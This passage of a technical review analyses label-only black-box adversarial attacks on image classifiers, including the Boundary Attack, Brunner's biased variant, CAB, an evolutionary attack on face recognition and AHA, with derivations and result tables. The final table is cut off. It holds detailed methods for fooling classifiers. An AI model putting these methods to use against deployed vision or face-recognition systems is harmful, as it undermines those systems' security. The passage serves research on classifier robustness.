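with δ₀ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.003. Shi and colleagues assume that a random image at a given distance from the original is more likely to be misclassified the greater that distance is. Steps of constant length would then succeed less often as the distortion falls, and the schedule is meant to compensate.

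The schedule shortens the steps only after a success, so it never shortens initial steps that are too long to succeed. If the initial steps do succeed, the schedule soon makes them too short. The best source step is roughly proportional to the square of the distortion. If ε is the source step as a fraction of the distortion, a success at ε = 0.003 reduces the distortion by 0.3% and the best source step by 0.6%, but the schedule reduces the actual source step by 1%. At ε = 0.001, a success reduces the best source step by only 0.2%, but the schedule still reduces the actual one by 1%.

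The total length of all the source steps is therefore limited, however many queries the attack makes:

0.003 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.003/(1 − 0.99) = 0.3.

The effect of this limit depends on the unit of the step lengths. As printed, Shi and colleagues' formula multiplies each step length by a vector of length 1, so the steps are absolute L2 distances, and the source steps can bring the image at most 0.3 closer to the original. If the steps are instead fractions of the current distortion, as in the Boundary Attack, the source steps can reduce the distortion by at most 26%, a factor of e^(−0.3) = 0.74.

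In the published results, every reduction is larger than 26%, and all but one are larger than 0.3. CAB made 300 queries per image in each of these tests:

| Test | Distortion at the start | Distortion after CAB | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, median | 0.496 | 0.269 | 0.227 (46%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, mean | 2.066 | 1.202 | 0.864 (42%) |
| CIFAR-10, median | 8.429 | 5.414 | 3.015 (36%) |
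| MNIST, median | 5.866 | 3.163 | 2.703 (46%) |

If the same step settings applied throughout, relative source steps alone can't explain any of these reductions, and absolute source steps could explain only the Tiny-ImageNet median. Some of the remaining reduction may come from the random part of the move, since CAB's formula doesn't require this part to be perpendicular to the direction of the original. The code may also differ from the printed formula.

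The steps seem more likely to be relative than absolute. In the CIFAR-10 test, the ordinary Boundary Attack reduced the median distortion by 1.74, but 300 absolute source steps of 0.003 add up to only 0.9. The code for *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Attack with Customized Iteration and Sampling* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022), which presents a later attack, also requires Foolbox. Brunner and colleagues describe the steps in the Boundary Attack's original code as relative.

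The limit is severe even with relative steps when a targeted attack starts from a photograph of another class. From a starting distortion of 50, the source steps alone could never reduce it below 37. To reach a distortion of 5, the steps would have to total at least ln 10, or about 2.3. With ε₀ = 0.003, each success could then shorten the steps by no more than about 0.13%.

CAB's main experiments avoided this situation. They started from adversarial images made with a surrogate model, which were already close to the originals, and used only 300 queries. If a quarter of those queries succeed, the steps are still 47% of their initial length at the end.

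Shi and colleagues tested how much the schedule helps on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64. Without the schedule, a version of CAB that adapts the random step to the current distortion reached a median distortion of 0.314. Adding the schedule lowered the median by 7%, to 0.293. The mean fell by only 1%, from 1.275 to 1.264, so the schedule did little for the images with the largest distortions. A version that also learned from failed proposals reached a median of 0.304, compared with 0.269 for the full attack. If the schedule is the only difference between those two, it lowered the median by 12% and the mean by 3%.

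These gains were probably measured against constant steps, since Shi and colleagues describe the step length in earlier decision-based attacks as constant. But the original Boundary Attack adjusts both steps throughout, and Brunner and colleagues' version changes them after failures. The ablation therefore provides no evidence that the schedule is better than either rule.

### Early and late stages

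For the first several thousand queries, the failure count is the most plausible of the three rules. The distortion changes quickly at this stage, which makes success rates hard to measure, and the attack doesn't need to search for starting values if it is given reasonable ones. Brunner and colleagues' experience supports this choice, but their published ablation compares kinds of random steps, not rules for step length.

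Measured success rates become more useful later in the attack. At a distortion of 5 in the flat-boundary example, 100 queries at the best step lengths change the best source step by only 0.3%, so the attack can collect hundreds of results before they are out of date. The CAB schedule is best suited to a short run that starts close to the original. Shi and colleagues plot results for up to about 4,000 queries, and CAB still does better than the other attacks, but those curves don't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the rest of the method.

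Brunner and colleagues suggested, but did not test, combining their rule with parts of the original one in the late stage, or gradually shortening the steps to which the attack returns. None of these papers compares the three rules with the same starting images, random steps and query budget, so the ranking by stage rests mostly on the flat-boundary model and on remarks about tuning. More recently, Duwe (2026) partly automated the tuning in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, using automated algorithm configuration software to optimise an evolutionary attack.

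The model also suggests a simpler rule that these papers do not test. The attacker always knows the current distortion, so the attack could make ε proportional to the square of the distortion, set δ = √(2ε), and use a failure count to correct the starting value. The source steps would then shrink only as fast as the distortion requires, and their total length would have no fixed limit, unlike in CAB. On a strongly curved boundary, the sideways step might still have to be shorter than √(2ε).

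## Larger steps where the two images differ

In the original Boundary Attack, the random part of a step doesn't depend on the images. On average it changes an empty sky as much as the animal below it, even if the current image and the original already have the same sky. The biased Boundary Attack, by Brunner and colleagues, instead draws the random part from a distribution that favours changes likely to be useful. It uses three biases. A regional mask enlarges the step wherever the current image still differs from the original. Low-frequency noise changes neighbouring pixels together. Gradients from a surrogate model steer the step toward directions that would fool a similar classifier.

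The argument for the mask is that parts of the starting image may already match the original. Adding noise to these parts moves them away from the values they should have at the end, so the attack has to undo it later.

### How the mask changes a step

Let X_adv be the current adversarial image, X_orig the original and η the random sideways direction. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, gives the mask as

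M = |X_adv − X_orig|

and applies it as

η ← M ⊙ η, then η ← η / ‖η‖,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers value by value. The second operation scales the direction back to length 1, so a smaller step in one region means a larger step elsewhere. The attack recomputes the mask at every step. This takes no queries, because the attacker already has both images.

Suppose the two images differ by 0.1 in 90% of their pixels and by 0.5 in the other 10%, equally in all three colours. The distortion in a 299 × 299 image is then 95.5. A step's energy in a region is the sum of its squared changes there, which is proportional to the number of pixels times the squared mask. The energy is therefore proportional to 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 in the first group and 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 in the second, so the first group's share is 0.009/0.034, or about 26%. The typical changes below are for a sideways step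 of 5% of the distortion.

| | Pixels that differ by 0.1 | Pixels that differ by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pixels | 90% | 10% |
| Share of step energy without the mask | 90% | 10% |
| Share of step energy with the mask | 26% | 74% |
| Typical change per colour value without the mask | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| Typical change per colour value with the mask | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |

With the mask, each step changes every colour value by a random percentage of its remaining difference from the original, typically 5% in both groups. A value that already matches the original exactly never changes again, because its mask and its part of the source step are both zero.

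### Where the added distortion goes

Having to undo noise hinders the attack only indirectly. In the version described earlier, each sideways step ends with a return to the sphere around the original, which shrinks all the differences slightly to offset the added noise. An accepted step therefore leaves the same distortion with or without the mask.

In the example, the attack needs 652 accepted moves with a source step of 0.002 to reduce the distortion from 95.5 to 25.89, the success threshold that Brunner and colleagues use. If the noise is purely random, the versions with and without the mask end with the same total distortion but distribute it differently. Without the mask, the noise spreads the distortion over the whole image, and the share in the nearly matching 90% of pixels rises from 26% to 78%. The typical difference in those pixels falls only from 0.1 to 0.046, while the difference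 in the other pixels falls from 0.5 to 0.075. With the mask, the share stays at 26%, and the typical difference falls to 0.027 in the nearly matching pixels and 0.136 in the others.

The unmasked attack therefore adds noise where the images nearly match. But both versions need the same number of accepted moves, so the mask can save queries only by raising the acceptance rate.

### When the mask raises the acceptance rate

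This calculation extends the flat-boundary model from the earlier sections and doesn't come from the cited papers. Whether a move stays adversarial depends on how far the sideways step moves away from the boundary. Let ν be the sideways part of the boundary's perpendicular, scaled to length 1. The useful part of a random direction v is then its component along ν.

Without the mask, v spreads its energy evenly over N colour values, and the variance of v·ν is 1/N. With the mask, the change to value i is proportional to mᵢ, its entry in M, and the variance becomes Σmᵢ²νᵢ² / Σmᵢ². The mask therefore multiplies the variance by

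R = N Σmᵢ²νᵢ² / Σmᵢ².

The mask makes useful sideways steps larger and raises the acceptance rate if R is above 1, but lowers the rate if R is below 1. R depends on how much of ν's energy (the sum of its squared entries) lies where the images differ most. In the example, R is 0.29 times the share of this energy in the first group plus 7.35 times the share in the second, which is the 10% of pixels that differ. If those pixels hold half of the energy, R is about 3.8. If they hold 2%, it is about 0.44. R is 1 when they hold 10% of the energy, the same as their share of the pixels.

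In the formula for the acceptance rate, the mask replaces N with N/R:

P(accept) ≈ Q(√(N/R) (ε/δ + δ/2) cot θ).

With R = 3.8, an image with 268,203 colour values behaves like one with about 70,000. The number of queries is proportional to N when the steps have their best lengths, so the attack needs 3.8 times fewer queries. With R = 0.44, it needs 2.3 times as many.

The effect can be much larger with fixed steps. The next table gives the acceptance rate for an image exactly on the boundary, using the earlier case of a flat boundary at distance 1 with a sideways step of 0.05 and a source step of 0.002.

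| Distortion | No mask | Mask with R = 3.8 | Mask with R = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 37% | 15% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 4.2% | about 1 in 7 million |

An attacker can't calculate R, because ν is unknown. The mask is in effect a guess that the classifier is most sensitive where the images differ most. This is plausible if the target object in the starting image replaces something quite different in the original, but less so if the images show similar animals and differ most in the background, such as a white wall in one and a dark forest in the other. An attack can also use its past queries to learn where larger steps are worthwhile, as Shi and colleagues' CAB does.

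Li, Xu and colleagues, in *QEBA*, prove a similar condition for attacks that estimate a gradient at the boundary, as HopSkipJumpAttack does. Their attack draws its test vectors from a subspace with only n of the N dimensions. Let ρ be the length of the gradient's projection onto this subspace, as a fraction of the gradient's full length. For very small test vectors at right angles to one another, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient after B queries is

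cρ√(B/n),

where c is between 2/π and 1. Without the restriction, ρ is 1 and n is N. Apart from small changes in c, the restriction therefore helps if ρ² is greater than n/N, which means that the subspace must hold more of the gradient's energy than its share of the dimensions. A randomly chosen subspace gains nothing.

In their experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions could hold half of the gradient's length and thus a quarter of its energy. This gives R = 4, so by the formula the cosine should roughly double. They report that it rose from about 0.02 to 0.06 with 100 queries, but for their image size the formula gives at most 0.052 for the second value.

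### Whether a masked step is still sideways

In Brunner's formulas, the attack first removes the part of the random vector that points along the line to the original, then applies the mask. The mask changes the vector's direction, so it can bring back some of the removed part, and the formulas contain no second projection to remove it again.

In the example, this part is typically 0.18% of the step's length. A sideways step of 0.05 therefore makes the image drift toward or away from the original by about 0.009% of the distortion, roughly 1/22 of a source step of 0.002. There is no drift if the images differ by the same amount in some colour values and match everywhere else, because the masked step then stays at right angles to the line to the original.

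An implementation can correct the distance without projecting again. THU-ML's code for the unmasked attack measures the distance after the sideways step and lengthens or shortens the source step to make up for any deviation. The same correction would work with a mask.

Brunner also leaves out the return to the sphere, because it is negligible for a sideways step of 0.01. Without it, however, the sideways step of 0.05 that Brunner and colleagues used in 2019 would increase the distortion by 0.125%, cancelling more than 60% of the reduction from a source step of 0.002.

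### Smooth noise and surrogate gradients

The low-frequency bias replaces independent random numbers with Perlin noise, a function from computer graphics that generates smooth, natural-looking textures. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, whereas independent noise varies from pixel to pixel, and many defences filter out such fine-grained patterns before classification. Brunner and colleagues therefore expected smooth patterns to be more likely to change the label.

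The patterns can also be too smooth. Brunner tested frequencies from 1, which gives a few large blobs, to 128, which looks almost like independent noise. A frequency of 32 worked best, with 70% of attacks succeeding within 15,000 queries. The success rate was 25% at a frequency of 8 and 35% with independent noise. Attacks using the smoothest patterns got stuck early, and more queries didn't help. This fits the flat-boundary model, because an attack limited to a few kinds of pattern eventually runs out of useful directions it can sample, even though others remain.

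For the surrogate bias, the attacker calculates which change would push a surrogate model toward the target label, and keeps only the sideways part of this change. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the new direction is

(1 − w) × random direction + w × surrogate direction.

The weight w can be very small, because a random direction has a component of only about 1/518 along ν. If the surrogate is slightly wrong, and the cosine between its direction and ν is 0.05 in the unfavourable sense, a weight of w = 0.01 shifts the useful component by a quarter of its typical random variation, which does little harm. With w = 0.1, the shift is 2.9 times that variation, so nearly every draw leads toward the boundary.

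Brunner's measurements have the same pattern. With the surrogate bias alone, the success rate rose from 35% to 49% at w = 0.001 and to 62% at w = 0.01, then fell to 28% at w = 0.1. The choice of surrogate also mattered. At w = 0.001, two models combined reached 69%, while a model trained to resist adversarial examples reached 33%, slightly less than the 35% without a surrogate.

### What each bias contributed

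Brunner and colleagues measured the effect of the biases on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each attack had to make the 2015 classifier Inception-v3 return a chosen label, and succeeded if the distortion fell below 25.89 within 15,000 queries. Brunner repeated the test with 200 images in a 2022 dissertation.

| Biases | Success, 2019 | Success, 2022 | Median queries until success, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
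| None | 33% | 35% | about 25,400 |
| Mask | 44% | 54% | 13,914 |
| Low-frequency noise | 57% | 70% | 7,649 |
| Mask and low-frequency noise | 80% | 86% | 4,751 |
| All three | 85% | 94% | 3,906 |

The first median is an extrapolation, because fewer than half of those attacks had succeeded when the queries ran out. The biased attacks did 6 to 13 percentage points better in 2022. With 200 images, chance alone typically accounts for about 3 points, so different settings probably contributed. The attacks rank in the same order in both tests. Newer label-only attacks outperform the biased attack.

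The mask roughly halved the median number of queries. If the whole speed-up came from the acceptance rate, and the steps were near their best lengths, R would be about 1.8. In an image like the one in the example, the tenth of the pixels that differ would then hold about 22% of ν's energy.

The biased attack also won second place in the targeted track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a competition between attacks and defences. Brunner and colleagues ran out of time to include the mask in their entry, so this result is not evidence that the mask helps. The entry could make up to 1,000 queries for each 64 × 64 image. Against the five best defences, low-frequency noise reduced the median distortion from 20.2 to 15.1, and surrogate gradients reduced it further to 9.5.

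### Why the mask and smooth noise work well together

In the 2019 test, the mask alone added 11 percentage points to the success rate and low-frequency noise alone added 24, but together they added 47. Neither makes the other redundant, because the mask determines where the image changes and the noise determines the pattern of the change.

In the flat-boundary model, the variance of the useful component with both biases is R multiplied by the gain from smooth noise after the mask has weighted ν. If the weighting doesn't change how smooth ν is, the two speed-ups multiply. In the 2022 medians, the mask made the attack 1.8 times faster and low-frequency noise made it 3.3 times faster. Multiplying these gives 6.0, close to the measured speed-up of 5.3 with both.

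The large jump in the success rate therefore doesn't require a special interaction between the biases. A sixfold speed-up brings many more images below the threshold within 15,000 queries than one would expect from the two smaller speed-ups separately. The measured speed-up was below 6.0, perhaps because the mask contains the sharp edges of both photographs, so multiplying a smooth pattern by it adds back some fine detail. The shortfall may be larger than it seems, since Brunner considers the extrapolated median an underestimate.

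### Weaker masks, grey masks and patches

Brunner also tested masks of intermediate strength by mixing masked and unmasked steps. Without the other biases, the success rate was 35% both with no mask and at a strength of 0.25, 39% at 0.5, 41% at 0.75 and 54% at full strength. If the mask acted only through R at the start of the attack, the benefit should have risen more evenly.

A likely reason is that a weaker mask loses contrast during the attack. In the example, a mask at three-quarters strength still adds too much noise to the nearly matching pixels. When the distortion has fallen to 25.89, these pixels account for about 49% of it, up from 26%, so the recomputed mask is flatter. Only the full mask keeps the distribution of distortion stable on average.

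Brunner noticed that the full mask also amplifies a few brightly coloured blobs, especially when combined with low-frequency noise, and suspected a feedback loop. The percentage rule can create such a loop because a value that happens to move away from the original gets a larger mask and can then move further, while a value that happens to come close hardly changes any more. After 652 accepted moves at full step length, a value one standard deviation above the middle differs from the original about 3.6 times as much as the middle value does.

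Part of the problem is that the mask has a separate entry for each colour. If the two images differ mostly in blue at some pixel, nearly all later changes there are blue too. Brunner tried a grey mask, which uses the largest of the three differences for all three colours. With low-frequency noise, the grey mask lowered the success rate from 86% to 81% and raised the median number of queries from 4,751 to 5,607. In one example, a mushroom photograph, the grey mask gave a slightly higher final distortion (4.93 against 4.73), but the change was much harder to see.

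The mask should be most useful if the starting image differs from the original only in a small region. In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) created such images by pasting small patches of the target class into the original. In attacks that used the mask and low-frequency noise, this reduced the median number of queries from 5,485 to 1,541. But the 2022 tests suggest that the mask was not the main reason for the reduction, since patches reduced the median by 76% in attacks with only the mask and by 74% in attacks with no bias.

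### Images on which a bias did harm

Brunner and colleagues published the final distortions for three pairs of images after 15,000 queries:

| Biases | Snowplough to retriever | Goose to lipstick | Cello to black stork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.10 | 42.36 | 47.36 |
| Mask | 13.19 | 42.69 | 40.10 |
| Low-frequency noise | 20.40 | 34.92 | 12.20 |
| Surrogate gradients | 21.73 | 40.51 | 57.74 |
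| Mask and surrogate gradients | 12.40 | 41.69 | 41.84 |
| Low-frequency noise and surrogate gradients | 17.89 | 35.19 | 11.46 |
| Mask and low-frequency noise | 8.79 | 12.37 | 8.56 |
| All three | 8.28 | 10.54 | 5.90 |

The mask worked best on the snowplough, where the starting image and the original have similar backgrounds. It halved the distortion and did better than low-frequency noise. On the goose, it made the result slightly worse, but a difference of 0.33 between two random walks could easily be chance.

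The surrogate gradients did more harm on the cello, where they raised the final distortion by 22%. Adding them to the mask made the result slightly worse, but adding them to low-frequency noise improved it. Only one run is listed for each combination, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to a misleading surrogate.

The goose is also the clearest example of two biases working together. The mask did nothing on its own, but it reduced the distortion from 34.92 to 12.37 when combined with low-frequency noise. The flat-boundary model may explain this. At a distortion of 5 with fixed steps, the unbiased attack in the earlier example succeeds about three times in a trillion tries. Using the measured speed-ups of 1.8, 3.3 and 5.3 as R raises the rate to about one in 6 million with the mask, one in 12,000 with low-frequency noise and one in 700 with both. In 15,000 queries, the mask alone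 would make no visible difference, while both biases together would allow about twenty successful moves.

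## Learning from past queries where to step

The regional mask depends only on the current image and the original, so it stays the same even if the classifier rejects fifty moves in a row, although those rejections contain some information about the boundary. Several attacks try to use information from past queries. Some learn from accepted moves, some from rejected ones and some from both. They then adjust either the typical size of the random change to each colour value or its average direction.

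### How CAB draws a step

CAB, the attack by Shi and colleagues whose shrinking steps came up earlier, treats the current distortion as a record of past successes. Let zᵢ be the current difference from the original at colour value i. CAB draws the random change to that value from a normal distribution,

ηᵢ ~ N(−fᵢ, zᵢ²),

where zᵢ² is the variance and fᵢ is the average of the draws that have failed since the last success. Right after a success, fᵢ is 0 and the standard deviation is |zᵢ|. The draw is then the same as Brunner and colleagues' masked noise without the smooth patterns, so this part of CAB uses nothing beyond the two images.

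CAB then keeps the step only at the 20% of values with the largest distortion and sets it to zero elsewhere, including the source step. In the earlier example, where 10% of the pixels differ by 0.5 and the others by 0.1, this 20% consists of all the values that differ by 0.5 and a ninth of the others. The remaining 80% account for about 24% of the squared distortion. CAB chooses the 20% again before every query, so the remaining values don't change until the distortion elsewhere has fallen to their level.

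### The argument for proportional steps

Shi and colleagues offer a proof that this way of drawing steps reduces the distortion fastest. They write the distortion after a move as ‖αz + δβ‖, where β is the random direction scaled to length 1 and α is slightly below 1 because of the source step. Squaring gives

α²‖z‖² + 2αδ(z·β) + δ².

Only z·β depends on the draw. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is smallest when β points opposite to z, straight back to the original. The proof is correct up to this point. Shi and colleagues then note that the expected squares of the entries of β are in the same ratio as the variances, and conclude that the expected distortion is smallest when each standard deviation is proportional to |zᵢ|.

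This conclusion doesn't follow. The best direction in the proof is that of the source step, which the attack already takes without randomness. A random draw with mean zero is as likely to point away from the original as toward it. Shi and colleagues assume that the attack discards draws pointing away before it queries them, though their printed algorithm has no such check. Even with such a check, progress toward the original depends on the variance of z·η, which is Σzᵢ²σᵢ² for standard deviations σᵢ. With a fixed total variance, this sum is largest when all the variance goes to the most distorted value.

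The paper's two-dimensional example, with a distortion of (3, 1), shows the difference. If the attack keeps only random steps that point toward the original image, a step drawn with equal standard deviations moves the image toward the original by 64% of the step's length on average. Standard deviations in the ratio 3 to 1 raise this to 80%, but changing only the first coordinate gives 95%.

The effect is also small in a full-size image. In the 299 × 299 example, the component of a proportional draw along the line to the original is typically 0.45% of the step's length. With CAB's initial settings of δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.003, taken as fractions of the distortion, this component moves the image toward or away from the original by about a seventh of the source step. The δ² term matters more, because without a return to the sphere, a random step of 0.1 adds 0.5% to the distortion, while the source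 step removes 0.3%. The working code therefore probably corrects the distance in a way that the printed formula does not.

The proof's larger omission is that it does not account for whether the classifier still misclassifies the new image. If minimising distance were the only goal, the attacker could return to the original image. Proportional steps keep the image adversarial more often than equal steps only if the classifier is more sensitive where the distortion is large, which is the guess behind the regional mask.

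The paper is also inconsistent about whether the variance or the standard deviation should be proportional to the distortion. The introduction uses the variance, but the algorithm and the end of the proof use the standard deviation. A value with five times the distortion changes 2.2 times as much under the first rule and five times as much under the second. In the example, the strongly differing pixels would get 36% of the step's energy under the first rule and 74% under the second.

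### Steering away from failed draws

CAB uses rejected moves by shifting the next draw by −fᵢ, the negative of the average failed draw.

The flat-boundary model gives a rough idea of how much this helps. If 25% of draws succeed for an image exactly on the boundary, the shifted draw after one failure succeeds 33% of the time. If only 1% of draws succeed, the rate stays at about 1% after one failure, because nearly every draw fails whatever its direction, so a failure provides almost no information about which directions are better. In this model, the record is therefore least useful when successes are rare, whereas Shi and colleagues expected it to be useful late in the attack, when successes become rare.

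The algorithm as printed also quickly loses information about earlier failures, because it stores each failed draw with the shift already added. If the first failed draw is a, the next is −a + b, where b is fresh noise. If that fails too, the average of the two is b/2, which no longer contains a.

In the Tiny-ImageNet ablation mentioned earlier, steering away from failures reduced the median distortion by 3% when the step lengths were constant and by 8% when they followed the shrinking schedule. The means fell by 3% and 5%. Sampling larger changes where the distortion is larger had already reduced the median by 37%. The ablation has no run with equal standard deviations, but in a separate test with a similar starting median, the ordinary Boundary Attack reduced the median by only 25%. Most of CAB's advantage therefore seems to come from using the current distortion rather than the failed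 queries.

### CAB's results

In the CIFAR-10 test, which started from random noise, CAB's median distortion after 300 queries was 5.41, compared with 6.69 for the Boundary Attack, 6.41 for the biased Boundary Attack and 5.81 for an evolutionary attack. Shi and colleagues also tested 24 pairs of different surrogate and target models on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, starting from images that already fooled the surrogate. CAB had the lowest median distortion on all 24 pairs.

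These tests favour CAB somewhat. All four attacks used the same initial step lengths, with no separate tuning. Shi and colleagues describe the biased attack as sampling smooth noise and don't mention its regional mask, so it may have run without the component most like CAB. When the starting image came from the attacked model and was already very close to the original, the ordinary Boundary Attack did slightly better than CAB on all four ImageNet models.

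In *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2021) tested CAB again on more models, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches. The table gives median and mean distortions for untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. They ran the biased attack without a surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-101, median / mean | VGG-19, median / mean | Small vision transformer, median / mean |
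|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 16.25 / 18.17 | 8.96 / 10.92 | 21.52 / 36.53 |
| Evolutionary attack | 12.53 / 13.89 | 8.71 / 11.28 | 24.21 / 37.96 |
| CAB | 11.20 / 19.52 | 3.95 / 9.07 | 18.69 / 44.85 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 9.00 / 9.78 | 5.44 / 6.85 | 13.86 / 28.36 |

CAB had a lower median than the Boundary Attack on all three models but a higher mean on two of them. It evidently made little progress on some images, possibly because the shrinking schedule limits its source steps. The biased attack did better than CAB on everything except the VGG-19 median.

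### Learning from accepted steps

The evolutionary attack in these tests comes from *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019). It adapts CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws random candidates and gradually reshapes the sampling distribution to resemble the successful ones. The full method learns how every pair of coordinates should vary together, which would require a matrix with about 37 million entries for the 45 × 45 colour grid the attack searches. The attack therefore keeps only the diagonal, one variance cᵢ per coordinate.

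For each query, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random change for each of the 6,075 coordinates, with variance proportional to cᵢ.
2. Choose a twentieth of the coordinates at random, favouring those with a large cᵢ, and set the others to zero.
3. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which makes it smooth.
4. Add a step of a fraction μ toward the original, and query the classifier.
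5. If the image is adversarial and closer than before, keep it and update the variances.

The update first adds the accepted change z to a running average of earlier ones:

p ← 0.99p + √(0.01 × 1.99) z/σ, then cᵢ ← 0.999cᵢ + 0.001pᵢ²,

where σ is the overall scale of the random step. If accepted steps keep pushing a coordinate in the same direction, its entry in p grows and so does its variance. If they push it back and forth, the changes mostly cancel.

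This learning is slow because each success replaces only 0.1% of each variance. If a fifth of the queries succeed, the initial values still make up 82% of the weight in the variances after 1,000 queries and 14% after 10,000. An attack limited to a few hundred queries ends before it has learned much.

The fraction μ follows the one-fifth success rule, an old rule for evolution strategies. The attack multiplies μ by exp(P − 0.2), where P is the recent success rate. If 40% of recent moves succeed, μ grows by 22%, and if none do, it shrinks by 18%. The 20% target is close to the 23% success rate at which the walk is fastest in the flat-boundary model, but the rule changes only the source step. The scale of the random step stays proportional to the distance from the original.

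The paper sets σ to 1% of that distance, which makes sense if the distance is the root-mean-square difference, because the whole step is then 1% of the distortion. It can't be the L2 distance, because a full-resolution random step on the 112 × 112 face images would then be 1.9 times as long as the distance, and no move could bring the image closer.

The step toward the original is essential. Dong and colleagues (2019) prove in their supplementary material that without it, the chance of a random step bringing the image closer falls at least as fast as 1/n² in n dimensions. This bound is loose because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for almost any distribution. For normal draws of a fixed size per coordinate, the chance falls exponentially with n.

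### What the learned variances contribute

Dong and colleagues tested the components on SphereFace, a face-recognition network. Dodging is the untargeted attack, and impersonation is the targeted one. The table gives the mean squared change per colour value after 10,000 queries, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Version | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, all coordinates | 2.6 | 1.9 |
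| Learned variances, all coordinates | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Learned variances, coordinates chosen with equal probability | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Learned variances, coordinates chosen by variance | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| The last version on the 45 × 45 grid | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The learned variances alone reduced the squared change by only 5 to 8%. Using them to choose coordinates reduced it by another 13 to 15%. Choosing coordinates at random also helped, but this may be partly because the steps were shorter. The attack doesn't rescale the step after setting most of its coordinates to zero, so keeping a twentieth of them shortens the step to about 22% of its original length.

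The coarse grid gave by far the largest gain, cutting the squared change about fivefold without using any past queries. The evolutionary attack's strong results are therefore mostly evidence that smooth, low-resolution steps work well. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 queries, the evolutionary attack reached a mean squared change of 0.00099, compared with 0.010 for the Boundary Attack. These figures correspond to changes of about 8 and 25 brightness levels per colour value.

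### Keeping track of direction

A variance has no sign. If accepted moves have repeatedly made a region brighter, a larger variance makes the next change there larger, but just as likely to darken the region as to brighten it. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, therefore leave the variances equal and learn the mean. Their attack, AHA, dates from 2021. It draws η from a normal distribution with mean μ, here a vector and not the step fraction of the evolutionary attack, and updates this mean after every query:

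μ ← 0.99μ + 0.01η after a success, and μ ← 0.99μ − 0.01η after a failure.

Unlike CAB, AHA keeps its record after a success, and the record fades over the next hundred or so queries. Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that the boundary is flat near an image, so a direction that recently led away from it should still do so after a small move.

The flat-boundary model can estimate the benefit. Let m be the distance by which the mean has shifted away from the boundary, measured in standard deviations of a draw. If the acceptance rate without a shift is Q(t), the rate with it is Q(t − m). A success adds its fresh noise to the shift, while a failure subtracts its noise and shrinks the existing shift by 2%. These effects balance when

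m = φ(t − m) / (1 − Q(t − m)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For an image on the boundary and fixed step lengths, an acceptance rate of 25% then rises to 65%, and one of 10% to 16%. A rate of 1% rises only to 1.1%. The record is therefore valuable only if the attack also keeps its source steps short enough for a fair share of moves to succeed.

AHA adjusts the source step every 30 queries. For each move, it divides the actual reduction in distance by the reduction expected if the random part of the move had not lengthened the distance. This ratio is 0 for a failure and close to 1 for most successes. AHA then multiplies the source step by (r + 0.8)², where r is the recent average of the ratio. The multiplier is 1 at r = 0.2, so the rule resembles the one-fifth success rule but gives less weight to successes that reduced the distance only a little.

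Li and colleagues also tried other constants, which change the average ratio at which the step stays the same. The table gives the mean L2 distortion after 20,000 queries in targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images.

| Multiplier | Average ratio at which the step stays the same | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r + 0.9)² | 0.1 | 9.64 | 16.60 |
| (r + 0.8)² | 0.2 | 6.20 | 10.98 |
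| (r + 0.7)² | 0.3 | 8.33 | 13.65 |
| (r + 0.6)² | 0.4 | 20.81 | 29.99 |

Three other formulas with a balance point of 0.2 ended between 6.15 and 6.40 on ResNet-50, so the balance point matters much more than the shape of the formula. The plain one-fifth success rule reached 6.64, so partial credit improved the result by about 7%. A best value near 20% agrees with the flat-boundary model, but the model doesn't predict such a poor result at 40%.

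### How much the history helps AHA

With the same steps, AHA reached 6.20 on ResNet-50 when it learned from both failed and successful queries, 6.95 when it learned only from failures, and 7.47 when it learned only from successes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two to the larger number of failures, since fewer than 30% of queries succeed. In the flat-boundary model, however, unshifted draws average to zero, so the sum of the failures points toward the boundary exactly as strongly as the sum of the successes points away from it. Because there are more failures, their sum also contains more noise. The model therefore explains why using both is best, but not why failures alone did better than successes alone.

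The ablation has no version without history, so it doesn't measure the history's full contribution. Like the evolutionary attack, AHA draws its changes at low resolution, with a sixteenth of the original dimensions. At full resolution, its distortion on ResNet-50 was 10.82, worse than the 8.24 that the evolutionary attack reached at low resolution.

AHA's distortion was lower than that of the best rival on each model, by 9% on VGG-16, 25% on ResNet-50 and 22% on Inception-v3. Li and colleagues report a reduction of at least 24.3% relative to the second-best attack, which they take to be the evolutionary one. But SurFree, an attack that follows geometric paths, did better than the evolutionary attack on two of the three models.

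Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, tested AHA on 1,000 targeted ImageNet pairs. On ResNet-50, AHA's median distortion after 20,000 queries was 6.45, close to the mean in the original AHA paper. The most informative comparison is with CGBA-H, a 2023 attack that estimates the direction of the boundary and searches along a curve.

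| Queries | ResNet-50, AHA | ResNet-50, CGBA-H | Vision transformer, AHA | Vision transformer, CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.07 | 58.82 | 49.54 | 49.39 |
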